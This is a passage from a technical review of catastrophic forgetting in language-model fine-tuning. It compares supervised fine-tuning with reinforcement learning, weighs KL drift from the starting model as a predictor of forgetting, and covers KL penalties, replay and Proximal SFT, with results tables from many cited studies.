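A language model can produce many kinds of text, so two curves probably represent it better than one. But the two runs differed in learning rate as well as in the direction of the KL. The forward-KL run's learning rate was 15 times that of the reverse-KL run. At the lower rate, the forward-KL run failed to learn the new mode.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proved a version of the two-curve result. Suppose the target contains a share s of old behaviour and the model produces it with probability b. If old and new texts don't overlap, the part of the reverse KL that depends on b is:

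b ln( b / s ) + (1 − b) ln( (1 − b) / (1 − s) )

This is zero at b = s and positive everywhere else, so the best model keeps the right share of old behaviour. The old curve also stays in place if it was already correct. Only samples that could be mistaken for the other behaviour can move it, and these quickly become rare as the curves separate. With equal shares, the bound on their frequency falls from 0.07 to 0.0002 when the distance between the curves doubles from four standard deviations to eight.

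The weakness of this explanation is that the two methods get different targets. The reinforcement learning target already contains the old behaviour, while the SFT target contains only new texts. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparison therefore depends on the targets as well as the objectives. If its data included old examples, SFT would keep the old behaviour too.

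In real reinforcement learning, the reward determines whether the target contains the old behaviour. The penalised target multiplies each reply's original probability by exp(r/β). Suppose the old and new behaviours each have a probability of 0.5 on some prompt. If both earn a reward of 1, the old behaviour's probability stays at 0.5. If the old behaviour earns 0 and the new one earns 1, then at β = 0.05 the old behaviour's probability in the target falls to about two in a billion. The theorem thus supports reinforcement learning when both behaviours earn the same reward, but when the new one earns more, both methods train the model to drop the old one.

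### Errors from copying a teacher's style

Liang and colleagues ask how correct demonstrations could make a model answer old questions wrongly. They study a simple classifier that chooses between two meanings and can express each with several words. The SFT teacher always picks the right meaning but prefers certain words, while the reinforcement learning reward depends only on the meaning.

Suppose the right answer to an old question is yes. The model gives "yes" and "correct" a probability of 0.275 each, and "no" and "incorrect" 0.225 each. It then trains on a new task whose teacher nearly always uses "no" instead of "incorrect". This preference spreads to the old question, where "no" rises to 0.40 and "incorrect" falls to 0.05. "Yes" and "correct" still have a combined probability of 0.55, but "no" is now the most likely word, so a model that outputs its most likely word gets the question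 wrong.

In the mathematical model, both methods push the meaning in the same direction. The reinforcement learning step equals the SFT step multiplied by the probability that the model already gives to the right meaning, so it is much smaller when the model is usually wrong. With SFT, the model also learns the teacher's style preferences, but with reinforcement learning, a model that starts with no style preferences never develops any. Liang and colleagues prove that, when the teacher's preference is stronger for one meaning than for the other and the new prompts have a nonzero average in the model's coordinates, SFT causes errors on an old task that the model had mastered, but reinforcement learning does not.

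In the idealised version with unlimited data, these errors disappear if SFT continues for long enough in small steps, because the model's confidence in the meaning becomes so high that style no longer matters. In a simulation of eight tasks in a row with only 25 prompts each, reinforcement learning made errors too, but it forgot less than SFT at every learning rate. When the teachers had no preferred words, the gap between the methods disappeared with unlimited data, which supports the explanation that style causes the gap.

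The assumption that the model starts without preferences is unrealistic for a language model, which learns many in pretraining. In the three-answer example, reinforcement learning pushes two equally likely right answers equally, but if the model already prefers one, it strengthens that preference. Reinforcement learning could therefore exaggerate the model's own style, although it wouldn't copy a teacher's.

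### When reinforcement learning forgets

Even the smallest possible drift is large if the starting model is rarely right. It is 6.9 nats for a model that is right once in a thousand attempts, compared with 0.69 nats for one that is right half the time. In their simulation with two bell curves, Chen and colleagues moved the new mode further from the spare curve, from a distance of 3 to 4, 5 and 6. As the distance grew, reinforcement learning began to lose the old mode as well.

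Larger models can show the same weakness. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models that handle images and text on a series of recent and varied reasoning tasks, and found that standard reinforcement learning still forgot earlier ones. They argue that earlier studies relied on outdated tests or on tasks that were too alike. They also argue that forgetting comes from drift on prompts from earlier tasks, which the drift penalty misses because it measures KL on prompts from the current task. The penalty in InstructGPT had the same limitation.

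Cheng and colleagues found both gains and losses. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model, and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model, on 48,000 maths problems. They list no drift penalty among their settings. For comparison, they fine-tuned both models on 40,000 maths solutions written by Qwen3-32B. The table gives some of the scores. AIME 2024 is a maths competition, GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and ACPBench tests planning.

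| Test | Qwen at start | After GRPO | After SFT | Gemma at start | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| Tool use | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |

Of the 14 tests outside maths, reinforcement learning lowered Qwen's score on six and Gemma's on ten. SFT lowered Qwen's on ten and Gemma's on all 14, usually by much more. Some of those SFT losses are exaggerated, though. Both SFT models scored exactly 0.0 on two of the tests, which suggests they gave no answer the software could score. The SFT learning rate was also 50 times the one for reinforcement learning, and Qwen learned far more maths from SFT, so the two methods weren't compared at equal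 maths performance.

SFT did better than reinforcement learning on some tests outside maths. It raised Qwen's score on GPQA-Diamond by 13.7 points, against 4.9 for GRPO, while the same demonstrations lowered Gemma's score. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the teacher was another Qwen model, whose ways of solving problems were already fairly likely for the Qwen student. That would fit the on-policy explanation, since a similar teacher writes replies that the student might have written itself. But Gemma, unlike Qwen, had already been through instruction tuning, so it may have had more to lose. An experiment with several teachers for one student would be a better test.

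Cheng and colleagues' theory explains how reinforcement learning can help on one task and hurt on another. Training on maths makes every approach that works on the maths problems more likely, both on those problems and on other prompts that the model represents similarly. The model improves on the other prompts if at least one of these approaches also works for them, and forgets if none does.

One prompt in the tool-use test asked for five facts about axolotls, and the base model correctly made one call to the tool that supplies them. After reinforcement learning on maths, the model made the same correct call but then kept writing, inventing further steps of the exchange and repeating the call, so its reply counted as wrong.

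## Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

A model that has drifted far on its new task has usually forgotten more than one that has drifted little. Drift predicts smaller differences much less well, such as which of two SFT runs will cause more forgetting, and no theorem explains why drift predicts forgetting as well as it does.

### A test with digits and clothes

Shenfeld and colleagues propose, as an "empirical forgetting law", that KL(start||new), measured on prompts from the new task, predicts how much a model forgets, whichever method trained it. If this held in general, a developer could estimate forgetting without testing everything the model could do before.

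A proper test takes hundreds of training runs, so the experiment used a small image network. The new task, ParityMNIST, only requires the network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. For a picture of a 4, any of the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 counts as right. The task therefore has many equally good solutions, like a prompt with several correct replies. The old task, FashionMNIST, is to recognise items of clothing.

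The network was first trained on 500 pictures from each set, with each digit's label drawn at random from the five correct ones. It was then fine-tuned on digits alone, and forgetting was measured by how much worse it became at classifying clothes. In the reinforcement learning runs, GRPO rewarded any correct label. One version of SFT labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose at random between 0 and 4 for even digits, and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. Each method was run with 15 learning rates, two schedules and one or two passes over the data. Including checkpoints saved during training, this gave about 500 models per method.

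When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(start||new), the models from the different methods fell on the same curve. A quadratic fit had an R² of 0.96, meaning that it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. No other measure did as well:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(start‖new) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖start) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
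| Squared distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations, two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |

One of the weight measures used the old task's pictures to give more importance to the weights that mattered most for them, but it still reached only 0.58. The researchers also tested the idea that reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes few weights. The updates only appeared sparse because the 16-bit number format rounded away very small changes. With 32-bit numbers, the sparsity disappeared and performance stayed the same.

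The 0.96 figure probably overstates slightly how well drift predicts forgetting, because many of the points are checkpoints from the same run, and both drift and forgetting tend to grow as a run continues. But weight changes also accumulate during a run, and they predicted forgetting much less well.

The two orders of KL differ little in how well they predict forgetting. KL(start||new) may do slightly better because, as in the three-answer example, it keeps growing after KL(new||start) has levelled off.

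### Labels that keep the network close

A correlation can't show that drift causes forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues also controlled the drift directly. For each picture, they took the starting network's probabilities, set those of the wrong labels to zero, rescaled the rest, and drew the training labels from the result. As in the three-answer example, of all the distributions that always give a correct label, this one is closest to the starting network's.

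SFT on these "oracle" labels kept more of the old ability than reinforcement learning did, and gave the best trade-off in the study. In another test, SFT on labels from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. The trade-off depended on the distribution the network learned, not on the algorithm used to train it.

This is the best evidence for the law, but the setting was favourable. The network had already learned to tell odd from even in its first round of training, so training on the oracle labels did little more than correct its mistakes.

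A similar recipe worked much less well for language models. Chen and colleagues tested Self-SFT, in which the starting model answers each prompt five times and then trains on its own correct replies. These replies are samples from the oracle distribution, yet Self-SFT caused severe forgetting. It also moved the models far from where they started, so the result is consistent with the law. Five samples represent a distribution over long replies poorly, and a model can lower its loss by memorising them, so training on oracle data doesn't guarantee that the model stays close to its starting point.

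### Weaker results in language models

In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model runs, the R² of the quadratic fit fell to 0.71. They attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

Chen and colleagues checked the law on their two smallest models. The table shows KL(start||new) in nats and the average accuracy lost on other tasks in percentage points.

| Starting model | New task | Self-SFT: KL | Lost | SFT: KL | Lost | GRPO: KL | Lost |
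|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | IFEval | 52.4 | 6.9 | 61.1 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| | MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| | Countdown | 796.7 | 25.3 | 1254.7 | 24.2 | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct | IFEval | 25.0 | 3.0 | 47.8 | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| | MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 | 9.2 | 11.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| | Countdown | 896.1 | 19.5 | 846.6 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 0.9 |

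The reported correlation across all 18 models is 0.52. Its square, 0.27, is the figure to compare with an R² of 0.71, although the 0.71 comes from a more flexible curve.

Pooling the tasks makes the law look weaker than it is, because a nat of drift on one task isn't equivalent to a nat on another. GRPO on Countdown moved Llama by 70.6 nats and caused no forgetting, while Self-SFT on MMLU moved Qwen by only 3.0 nats and caused 14 points of forgetting. Within each task, the correlation between drift and forgetting, calculated from the same table, is 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown.

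But each of those correlations is based on six models and comes largely from the gap between GRPO and the other two methods. GRPO always had the smallest KL and forgot the least. Between Self-SFT and SFT, the method with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six comparisons.

Another comparison of similar methods also found no consistent relationship between drift and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* trained four post-trained models on news-style passages and biomedical documents, using several variants of fine-tuning. For two of these models, it correlated the average KL per token on the training data with the amount of forgetting, separately for each dataset and for two old skills. Five of the eight correlations were positive and three were negative, ranging from −0.55 to 0.54. Each was calculated from only six fine-tuned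 models, and in a sample that small, a correlation of 0.5 or stronger in either direction arises by chance nearly a third of the time. These results neither support nor refute the law.

*Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate its own behaviour when given extra information. Models that drifted more tended to lose more of their old abilities, but the rank correlation was only −0.19 for KL per token and −0.48 for KL per whole reply. Each condition had a single training run, so noise may partly explain why the correlations were weak.

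Comparisons that include more extreme cases tend to support the law. In *TMS* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), forgetting rose with KL on new-task prompts, and standard SFT had high values of both. In *GFT* (2026), SFT drifted furthest and forgot most, while GRPO drifted and forgot little. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned versions of the Mistral model in 48 ways, varying the data, the learning rate and the use of LoRA. Most runs drifted between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token, and beyond 0.3 the model's helpfulness collapsed. Drift may therefore be more useful for predicting a collapse than for ranking moderate runs.

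Khan and colleagues also propose a rival predictor, the distance between the model and the training replies, KL(data||new), measured on held-out examples. They report that it tracks forgetting among SFT-style methods, but it does badly within one of their own runs, which trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems. In the first 1,000 steps, the held-out loss, which stands in for this distance, improved from 1.88 to 0.44, while accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 66.9% to 52.3%. By step 5,000 the loss had risen to 0.98 and accuracy had fallen to 45.2%, so about two-thirds of the forgetting happened while the predictor was improving.

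Some later work already assumes the law holds. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) states it as an assumption of its theory, and *GFT* uses KL as a proxy for forgetting.

### More drift, less forgetting

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports an apparent direct counterexample. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct retained more of its old abilities after reinforcement learning on science questions than after SFT, even though reinforcement learning produced a larger KL from the starting model.

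One study suggests that internal circuits matter more than outputs. A circuit here is the set of attention heads that a model uses to choose its answer. The starting model's circuit had 297 heads. About 68% of these remained in the circuit after reinforcement learning, compared with 52% after SFT.

The comparison is indirect because the reinforcement learning run began from the SFT model. It shows what happens when reinforcement learning follows SFT, not how the two compare from the same start. The researchers also measured KL on prompts from the old tasks, whereas the law concerns KL on prompts from the new task. They don't give the KL values, so readers can't judge how large the difference was. They found the circuits using chemistry questions, which belong to the new task, so the overlap is weak evidence about the heads behind the old abilities. Still, the result suggests that more drift,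 even on the old tasks' prompts, doesn't necessarily mean more forgetting.

*CRAFT* (2026) found the reverse relationship across 11 tasks, with less forgetting after tasks that caused more drift (a rank correlation of −0.65). This is because the method merges the result of training on each task into a shared component, and gives it less weight the further it has drifted. The paper measures drift (as KL) before this merge and forgetting after it.

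### How the studies measured distance

The main studies differ in what they measured as well as in what they found:

| Study | KL estimate | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, image network | KL(start‖new) over ten labels | New task | R² of 0.96 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, language models | KL(start‖new), approximate | New task | R² of 0.71 |
| Chen and colleagues | KL(start‖new) from 100 held-out examples | New task | Correlation of 0.52 |
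| Rojas Nunez and colleagues | KL(start‖new) | Old tasks | Larger KL, less forgetting |

Researchers can calculate the KL exactly for a picture with ten possible labels, but for long replies they have to estimate it from samples, and a few unusual replies can dominate the average. If 99 replies have a log-ratio of 10 nats and one has 1,000, the average is 19.9, about twice the typical value. Shenfeld and colleagues don't explain how they estimated KL for the language models, so readers can't tell how much of the difference between their result and Chen and colleagues' comes from the estimate.

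### What the mathematics guarantees

A small KL does guarantee that a model's average score can't change much, provided that the KL comes from the prompts used in the test. Suppose each answer gets a score between 0 and 1. The average score over sampled answers can change by no more than the total variation between the two models, and Pinsker's inequality limits that in turn:

change in average score ≤ total variation ≤ √(KL / 2)

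The inequality holds for KL in either direction. At 0.02 nats, accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points. The limit rises to 50 points at 0.5 nats and 100 at 2 nats, where it rules nothing out. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality stays below 100 points, but at 2 nats it still allows a change of 93. Khan and colleagues prove a looser version of the first bound, √(2 × KL), which reaches 100 points at 0.5 nats.

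In *RL Forgets!*, Luo and colleagues apply the same inequality to whole answers, so the KL adds up over the tokens. For a 400-token solution, the limit of 2 nats averages 0.005 nats per token, well below the range where most of the 48 Mistral runs ended. For a one-letter multiple-choice answer, the same 2 nats apply to a single token.

The guarantee also covers only sampled answers. In the earlier near-tie, fine-tuning swapped probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40. The KL of 0.00025 nats limits the change in sampled accuracy to 1.1 points, and the actual change is 1 point. But if the model always gives its most likely answer, that answer changes from right to wrong.

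For loss, there is an exact result instead of a limit. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) considers a model that has learned an old task perfectly, so that its distribution equals the data's. The rise in its loss on that task is then:

Σ start(y) ln start(y) − Σ start(y) ln new(y) = KL(start||new)

KL(start||new) is therefore the natural direction to use when forgetting is measured as a rise in loss. But real models don't fit their old data perfectly, and some of what they lose may be memorised training examples. The paper notes that loss on the old training data can rise while loss on fresh data from the same task falls.

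None of these results explains the law, because they all concern KL on the old task's prompts. Khan and colleagues present their bound as a reason to expect KL to predict forgetting, but they measured KL on the new task. A model could completely change its answers to chemistry questions while leaving its answers to history questions untouched, or the reverse, without contradicting these results.

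### From the new task to the old one

Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what mechanism produces the law. The shared weights described earlier are probably part of the explanation, because changing the output on one prompt also changes outputs on others. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026) develops this idea for regression, where a model predicts numbers, and tries to predict, before training on the new task begins, how the old outputs will shift. For small changes, the shift on an old prompt equals the shift on the new prompt multiplied by the two prompts' overlap, a measure of how similar their gradients are.

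In this approximation, the overlap depends on the starting model and the prompts but not on the training labels. This would explain why different sets of labels in the digit experiment gave the same curve, and why a nat of drift on Countdown did less damage than one on MMLU. The explanation is only partial, because the gradients change during long training and whether a change helps or hurts depends on its direction.

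Shenfeld and colleagues found some support for a link at the level of single training steps. When they trained on the digits, the steps that increased KL more on the digits also tended to point more directly towards a higher loss on clothes.

The training method can weaken this link. Evolution strategies improve a model by adding random noise to its weights and moving towards the versions that score best. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared them with GRPO on a series of tasks, measuring KL(after||before) on every task after each stage of training. Evolution strategies caused larger shifts than GRPO on tasks the model wasn't training on. For example, training on maths moved the chemistry answers by 0.62 nats. Measuring drift only on the new task would miss this shift.

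Output distance can also be a poor guide to which abilities a model has kept. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models quickly stopped producing the missing rules, which is a large change in output. Yet for a long time they could still interpret those rules in a prompt and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after many times more training, as small random changes in the weights built up.

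Halving the learning rate roughly doubles the time until the model stops using the old rules, but quadruples the time until it can no longer interpret them. Two runs could therefore change a model's output in the same way but retain different amounts of knowledge.

### When the task needs a large shift

Some tasks require a large shift from the starting model. If that model gives an author's actual birthplace a probability of one in ten thousand, answering correctly every time requires at least 9.2 nats of drift on that question. If every nat of drift did the same damage, learning new facts would always do a lot of damage.

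Early evidence suggested that it does. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of training questions that the model couldn't already answer. The model learned the answers to these questions more slowly than the answers to the others. As it learned them, it also gave more wrong answers to questions it could answer before fine-tuning.

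More recent results also show that new facts can do this kind of damage, but suggest that it is avoidable. When Prashant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on invented authors with ordinary SFT, its score on HaluEval, a test of recognising false statements, fell by 9.8 points. With their own method, which lowers the learning rate on high-loss batches, the score rose by 3.3 points. Accuracy on the invented authors was almost the same, 83.3% against 83.5%, and the average score on the four general tests rose by 0.1 points instead of falling by 9.6. The researchers didn't report KL, but the model must have changed its answers about the invented authors substantially in both cases.

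Methods that limit drift by giving unlikely tokens less weight did worse on these facts, where the unlikely tokens were the names and places the model was supposed to learn. Three such methods cut the average drop on the general tests to 2.5 points or less, but scored only 53.8% to 62.5% on the new authors, compared with 53.5% before fine-tuning.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* also reports mixed results, from a comparison of news and biomedical documents. The news passages contradicted the models' existing knowledge, so they required a larger shift. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct gained 25 points on questions about the news and lost 25 in maths. With the biomedical documents, it gained 7 points on the questions and lost 15 in maths. But Qwen3-8B gained 13 points on the biomedical questions, and its scores in instruction following, maths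 and programming all rose slightly.

For a low-resource language such as Galician, which Prashant and colleagues also tested, how far the model must shift depends on what it can already do. If it can write Galician but usually answers in another language, training mostly changes which ability it uses. Most of the shift is then in the first few words, because a reply that begins in Galician is likely to continue in it. If the model writes Galician badly, it has to learn a new ability, and its vocabulary and grammar also have to change throughout the reply.

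A new style of reasoning can use steps the model already knows or unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning on Countdown moved Llama by 70.6 nats without any measured forgetting, presumably because the model built its solutions from familiar steps. A teacher's solutions may instead contain steps or phrases that the student would almost never write.

### Few changed tokens can still be a large shift

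Counts of changed tokens seem to suggest that the necessary shift is small. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* found that 92.2% of a tuned model's tokens were among the base model's three most likely tokens, and took this as a sign that tuning mostly teaches style. It also showed that a base model could rival some tuned models when prompted with a fixed instruction and three example exchanges.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) questioned this in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* They found that base models prompted this way still fell short of fine-tuned ones on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, especially when the base model was strong.

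The counts also don't measure distance. *The Imitation Game* found that after SFT on programming contests, 5.5% of the tokens had ranked below third in the starting model. That is 22 tokens in a 400-token reply. If the starting model gave each of them a probability of 1% and the new model is nearly certain of them, they contribute about 100 nats to KL(new||start), even if nothing else has changed.

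A count of unlikely tokens also doesn't show whether a change was necessary. An unlikely token may be part of a fact the model was supposed to learn, such as a birthplace, or just part of a phrase the teacher happened to use.

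## What does a drift penalty do in supervised fine-tuning?

A developer can add the RLHF drift penalty to the SFT loss, so that the loss increases with each nat of distance from the starting model. In the most thorough experiment on this, a small penalty cut forgetting almost in half without slowing learning. But the penalty applies whether the starting model's answers are right or wrong, so it preserves both. Other methods instead limit how strongly training can change each token's probability.

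### A mixture of the examples and the starting model

The penalised loss is:

loss = −Σ data(y) ln new(y) + β × KL(start||new)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy, and β is the price of a nat of drift. Suppose the KL is measured on the training prompts. It splits into two sums:

KL(start||new) = Σ start(y) ln start(y) − Σ start(y) ln new(y)

The first sum doesn't depend on the new model. The second is a cross-entropy with the starting model's probabilities in place of the data's, so it merges with the first term of the loss:

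loss = −Σ [ data(y) + β × start(y) ] ln new(y) + constant

This is ordinary SFT with a different target, and the best model is the target rescaled to add up to 1:

new(y) = ( data(y) + β × start(y) ) / (1 + β)

Speech researchers worked this out before language models were fine-tuned this way. *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2013) used the penalty to adapt a speech recogniser to a small dataset. *Empirical Evaluation of Speaker Adaptation on DNN based Acoustic Model* (2018) notes that the penalty is equivalent to changing the training target, and *DNN adaptation by automatic quality estimation of ASR hypotheses* (2017) describes the new target as an interpolation between the original model's output and the labels.

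In the three-answer example, the starting model gives the wrong answer A a probability of 0.5, and gives the right answers, B and C, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. If every demonstration gives C and β = 1, the optimum gives A 0.25, B 0.20 and C 0.55. The penalty keeps B, which plain SFT would have eliminated, but it also keeps A, which is still more likely than B. In RLHF, the reward lowers A relative to B. SFT has no reward, and neither A nor B appears in the data, so the loss treats them alike. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, saw the same effect in practice, where a stronger penalty undid beneficial changes in behaviour along with harmful ones.

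The order of the KL matters most when β is small. With KL(new||start), A and B also keep their five-to-four ratio, but their total is different:

| β | Penalty on KL(start‖new): A, B, C | Penalty on KL(new‖start): A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45, 0.36, 0.18 | 0.46, 0.37, 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.25, 0.20, 0.55 | 0.29, 0.23, 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.045, 0.036, 0.918 | 0.0002, 0.0002, 0.9996 |

KL(start||new) grows without limit as the probability of A or B approaches zero, so the new model always keeps some probability on both. KL(new||start) can't exceed 2.30 nats, which at β = 0.1 adds only 0.23 to the loss, so fitting the data still lowers the total. A β that works for one order of the KL may therefore be ineffective for the other.

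A KL(start||new) penalty also limits how well a model can learn something new. If the starting model gave a token almost zero probability, training can raise that probability to at most about 1/(1 + β), or 0.91 at β = 0.1. If a quotation contained 20 such tokens, sampling would reproduce them all only 15% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token would still get the quotation right.

The model reaches these end points only after very long training. Early on, the penalty has almost no effect, because it acts only once the model has drifted. Its gradient on each token's logit is β × (p_v − start_v), which is zero at the first step. The first update is therefore the same as in plain SFT, with the same large gradients on unlikely tokens.

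### Which prompts the penalty covers

The idea of preventing forgetting by matching a model's old outputs is usually traced to image recognition. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) credits it to Li and Hoiem (2016) in *Learning without Forgetting*. They wanted to teach an image network a new task without the old task's data. Before training, they ran the new images through the network and recorded its probabilities for the old labels. They then trained it to predict the new labels while giving the recorded probabilities for the old ones.

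Li and Hoiem warn that the new images may represent the old task poorly, but the method still preserved much of the old ability. Another team independently developed a nearly identical method but concluded that the old data was necessary. Li and Hoiem suggest that the two teams reached different conclusions because they chose different tasks. Li and Hoiem started from networks trained on large datasets and added smaller tasks, while the other team did the reverse.

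Their network had a separate output layer for each task. It could learn that a picture shows a kitchen without changing the probability that it shows a cat. A language model has only one output distribution, so on a training prompt, fitting the data means changing the same probabilities that the penalty is meant to keep close to the base model's.

This conflict disappears if the developer measures the KL on other prompts. In principle, the model could then minimize both terms by giving C every time on the training prompt and its old answers everywhere else. The only obstacle is that the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it to give C on one prompt can change its answers to others.

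A simple linear model shows how much it matters which prompt the penalty is applied to. Suppose a training prompt and an old prompt have hidden states of equal length and, as in the earlier example, each unit of learning on the training prompt moves the output on the old prompt by 0.6. A penalty on the training prompt doesn't change this ratio, so it can halve the drift on the old prompt only by halving the learning. A penalty on the old prompt lets training learn the full change on the training prompt without changing the output on the old one, though the weights have to move 25% further than they would without a penalty.

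The penalty protects only what its prompts cover. In InstructGPT, for example, a strong penalty on customers' prompts did not restore reading comprehension. Most of the experiments below apply the penalty to the training prompts, which requires no extra data.

### Riemer and colleagues' sweep

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the penalty on instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA, with added matrices that totaled less than 0.5% of each model's size. The five tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, were of the same kinds as in Luo and colleagues' 2023 study. Each task had only 1,000 training examples, and the results are averages over seven runs per setting.

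They penalised KL(new||start) on the training examples, with β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. They also tested what they call approximate replay. Qwen's pretraining data isn't public, so for each training example they mixed in one, three or seven random passages from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and trained on these passages by ordinary next-token prediction.

The first number in each cell of the table is the average drop in score on six general tests, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. A negative number means the score improved. The second number is the gain on the new task, measured by BERTScore, which uses another language model to compare a reply with a reference. All the models started with a BERTScore of around 81.

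| β | No replay | 1 passage per example | 3 passages | 7 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 / 2.5 | 5.4 / 2.4 | 4.6 / 2.5 | 4.9 / 2.5 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 / 2.7 | 2.8 / 2.6 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 2.0 / 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 / 1.8 | −0.1 / 1.5 | −0.1 / 1.7 | 0.1 / 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.7 | −0.2 / 0.4 | −0.1 / 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.4 |

(For three passages without a penalty, the paper prints an average gain of 2.7, but the figures for the four models average about 2.5.)

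Plain LoRA training lowered scores a lot for such small datasets. The drop was larger for bigger models, rising from 9.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 20.9 at 14 billion. The 14B model ended at about 47.4, slightly below the 1.5B model's score before fine-tuning. IFEval and HumanEval both require written answers, so some of the drop may come from a change in answer format, as in other narrow training.

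The smallest penalty reduced forgetting from 15.4 points to 8.4 without reducing the gain on the new task. At β = 0.01, the penalty prevented over 90% of the forgetting but reduced the gain by more than a quarter, and at β = 0.1 the models learned very little. Replay with one passage per example reduced forgetting to 5.4 points and left the gain almost unchanged, but increasing from three passages to seven didn't help further.

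The combination worked best. With β = 0.001 and three passages per example, the models learned as much as with plain fine-tuning and lost only 2.0 points. Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text the model had written itself, but the text wasn't varied enough to make much difference.

The penalty takes less computation than replay. The researchers estimate that it adds 50% to the computation of full fine-tuning, because the starting model also has to process each example. It also requires a second copy of the model in memory. With LoRA, no second copy is needed, because the software can recover the starting model by switching off the added matrices. The researchers argue that the extra computation is also small with LoRA, but this seems optimistic, because the added matrices change the hidden states in every later layer and the starting model still needs its own pass. Replay with one,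 three or seven passages multiplies both the computation and the disk space for data by two, four or eight, but needs no extra working memory.

All the runs used the same learning rate, so they don't show whether the penalty is better than lowering the learning rate. The values of β are also hard to transfer. In the three-answer example, a penalty on KL(new||start) with β = 0.1 still lets C reach 0.9996, but in these runs it prevented most of the learning, possibly because the software averaged the cross-entropy over tokens but summed the KL over the reply. That would make the penalty 100 times as strong for a 100-token reply.

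Riemer and colleagues present their work partly as a follow-up to *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld and colleagues, whose main result is that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT. They attribute this result to on-policy data and to the KL penalty that usually accompanies reinforcement learning. But *RL's Razor* used reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain its result. The evidence that the penalty helps in SFT comes from Riemer and colleagues' own experiments.

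### Limiting how fast a token can change

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow a different safeguard from reinforcement learning. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved too far from its value in a recent copy of the model. Proximal SFT applies the same limit to the training tokens. It maximises the average of:

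min( ratio, 1 + ε ), where ratio = new(token) / old(token)

Here "old" refers to the recent copy, and ε is 0.28 in the main experiments. Once a token's probability is more than 28% above its probability under the old copy, its gradient is zero until the software updates that copy.

If answer C starts with a probability of 0.1, it can rise to 0.128 before its gradient becomes zero, then to 0.164 after the first update of the copy. It needs nine such rounds to reach 0.9. A token that starts at 0.001 needs 28 rounds, while one that starts at 0.8 never reaches the limit. Proximal SFT therefore slows the rise of unlikely tokens without capping their eventual probability. Early in training, the tokens that hit the limit were mostly words like "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of long reasoning.

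The researchers trained two instruction-tuned models on long maths solutions for about ten passes. They compared Proximal SFT with plain SFT and KL-penalised SFT (β = 0.5), and chose checkpoints by maths performance. The table gives the average score on six maths tests, the average on seven other tests, and the separate score on IFEval, which is one of those seven.

| Starting model | Method | Maths | Other tests | IFEval |
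|---|---|---|---|---|
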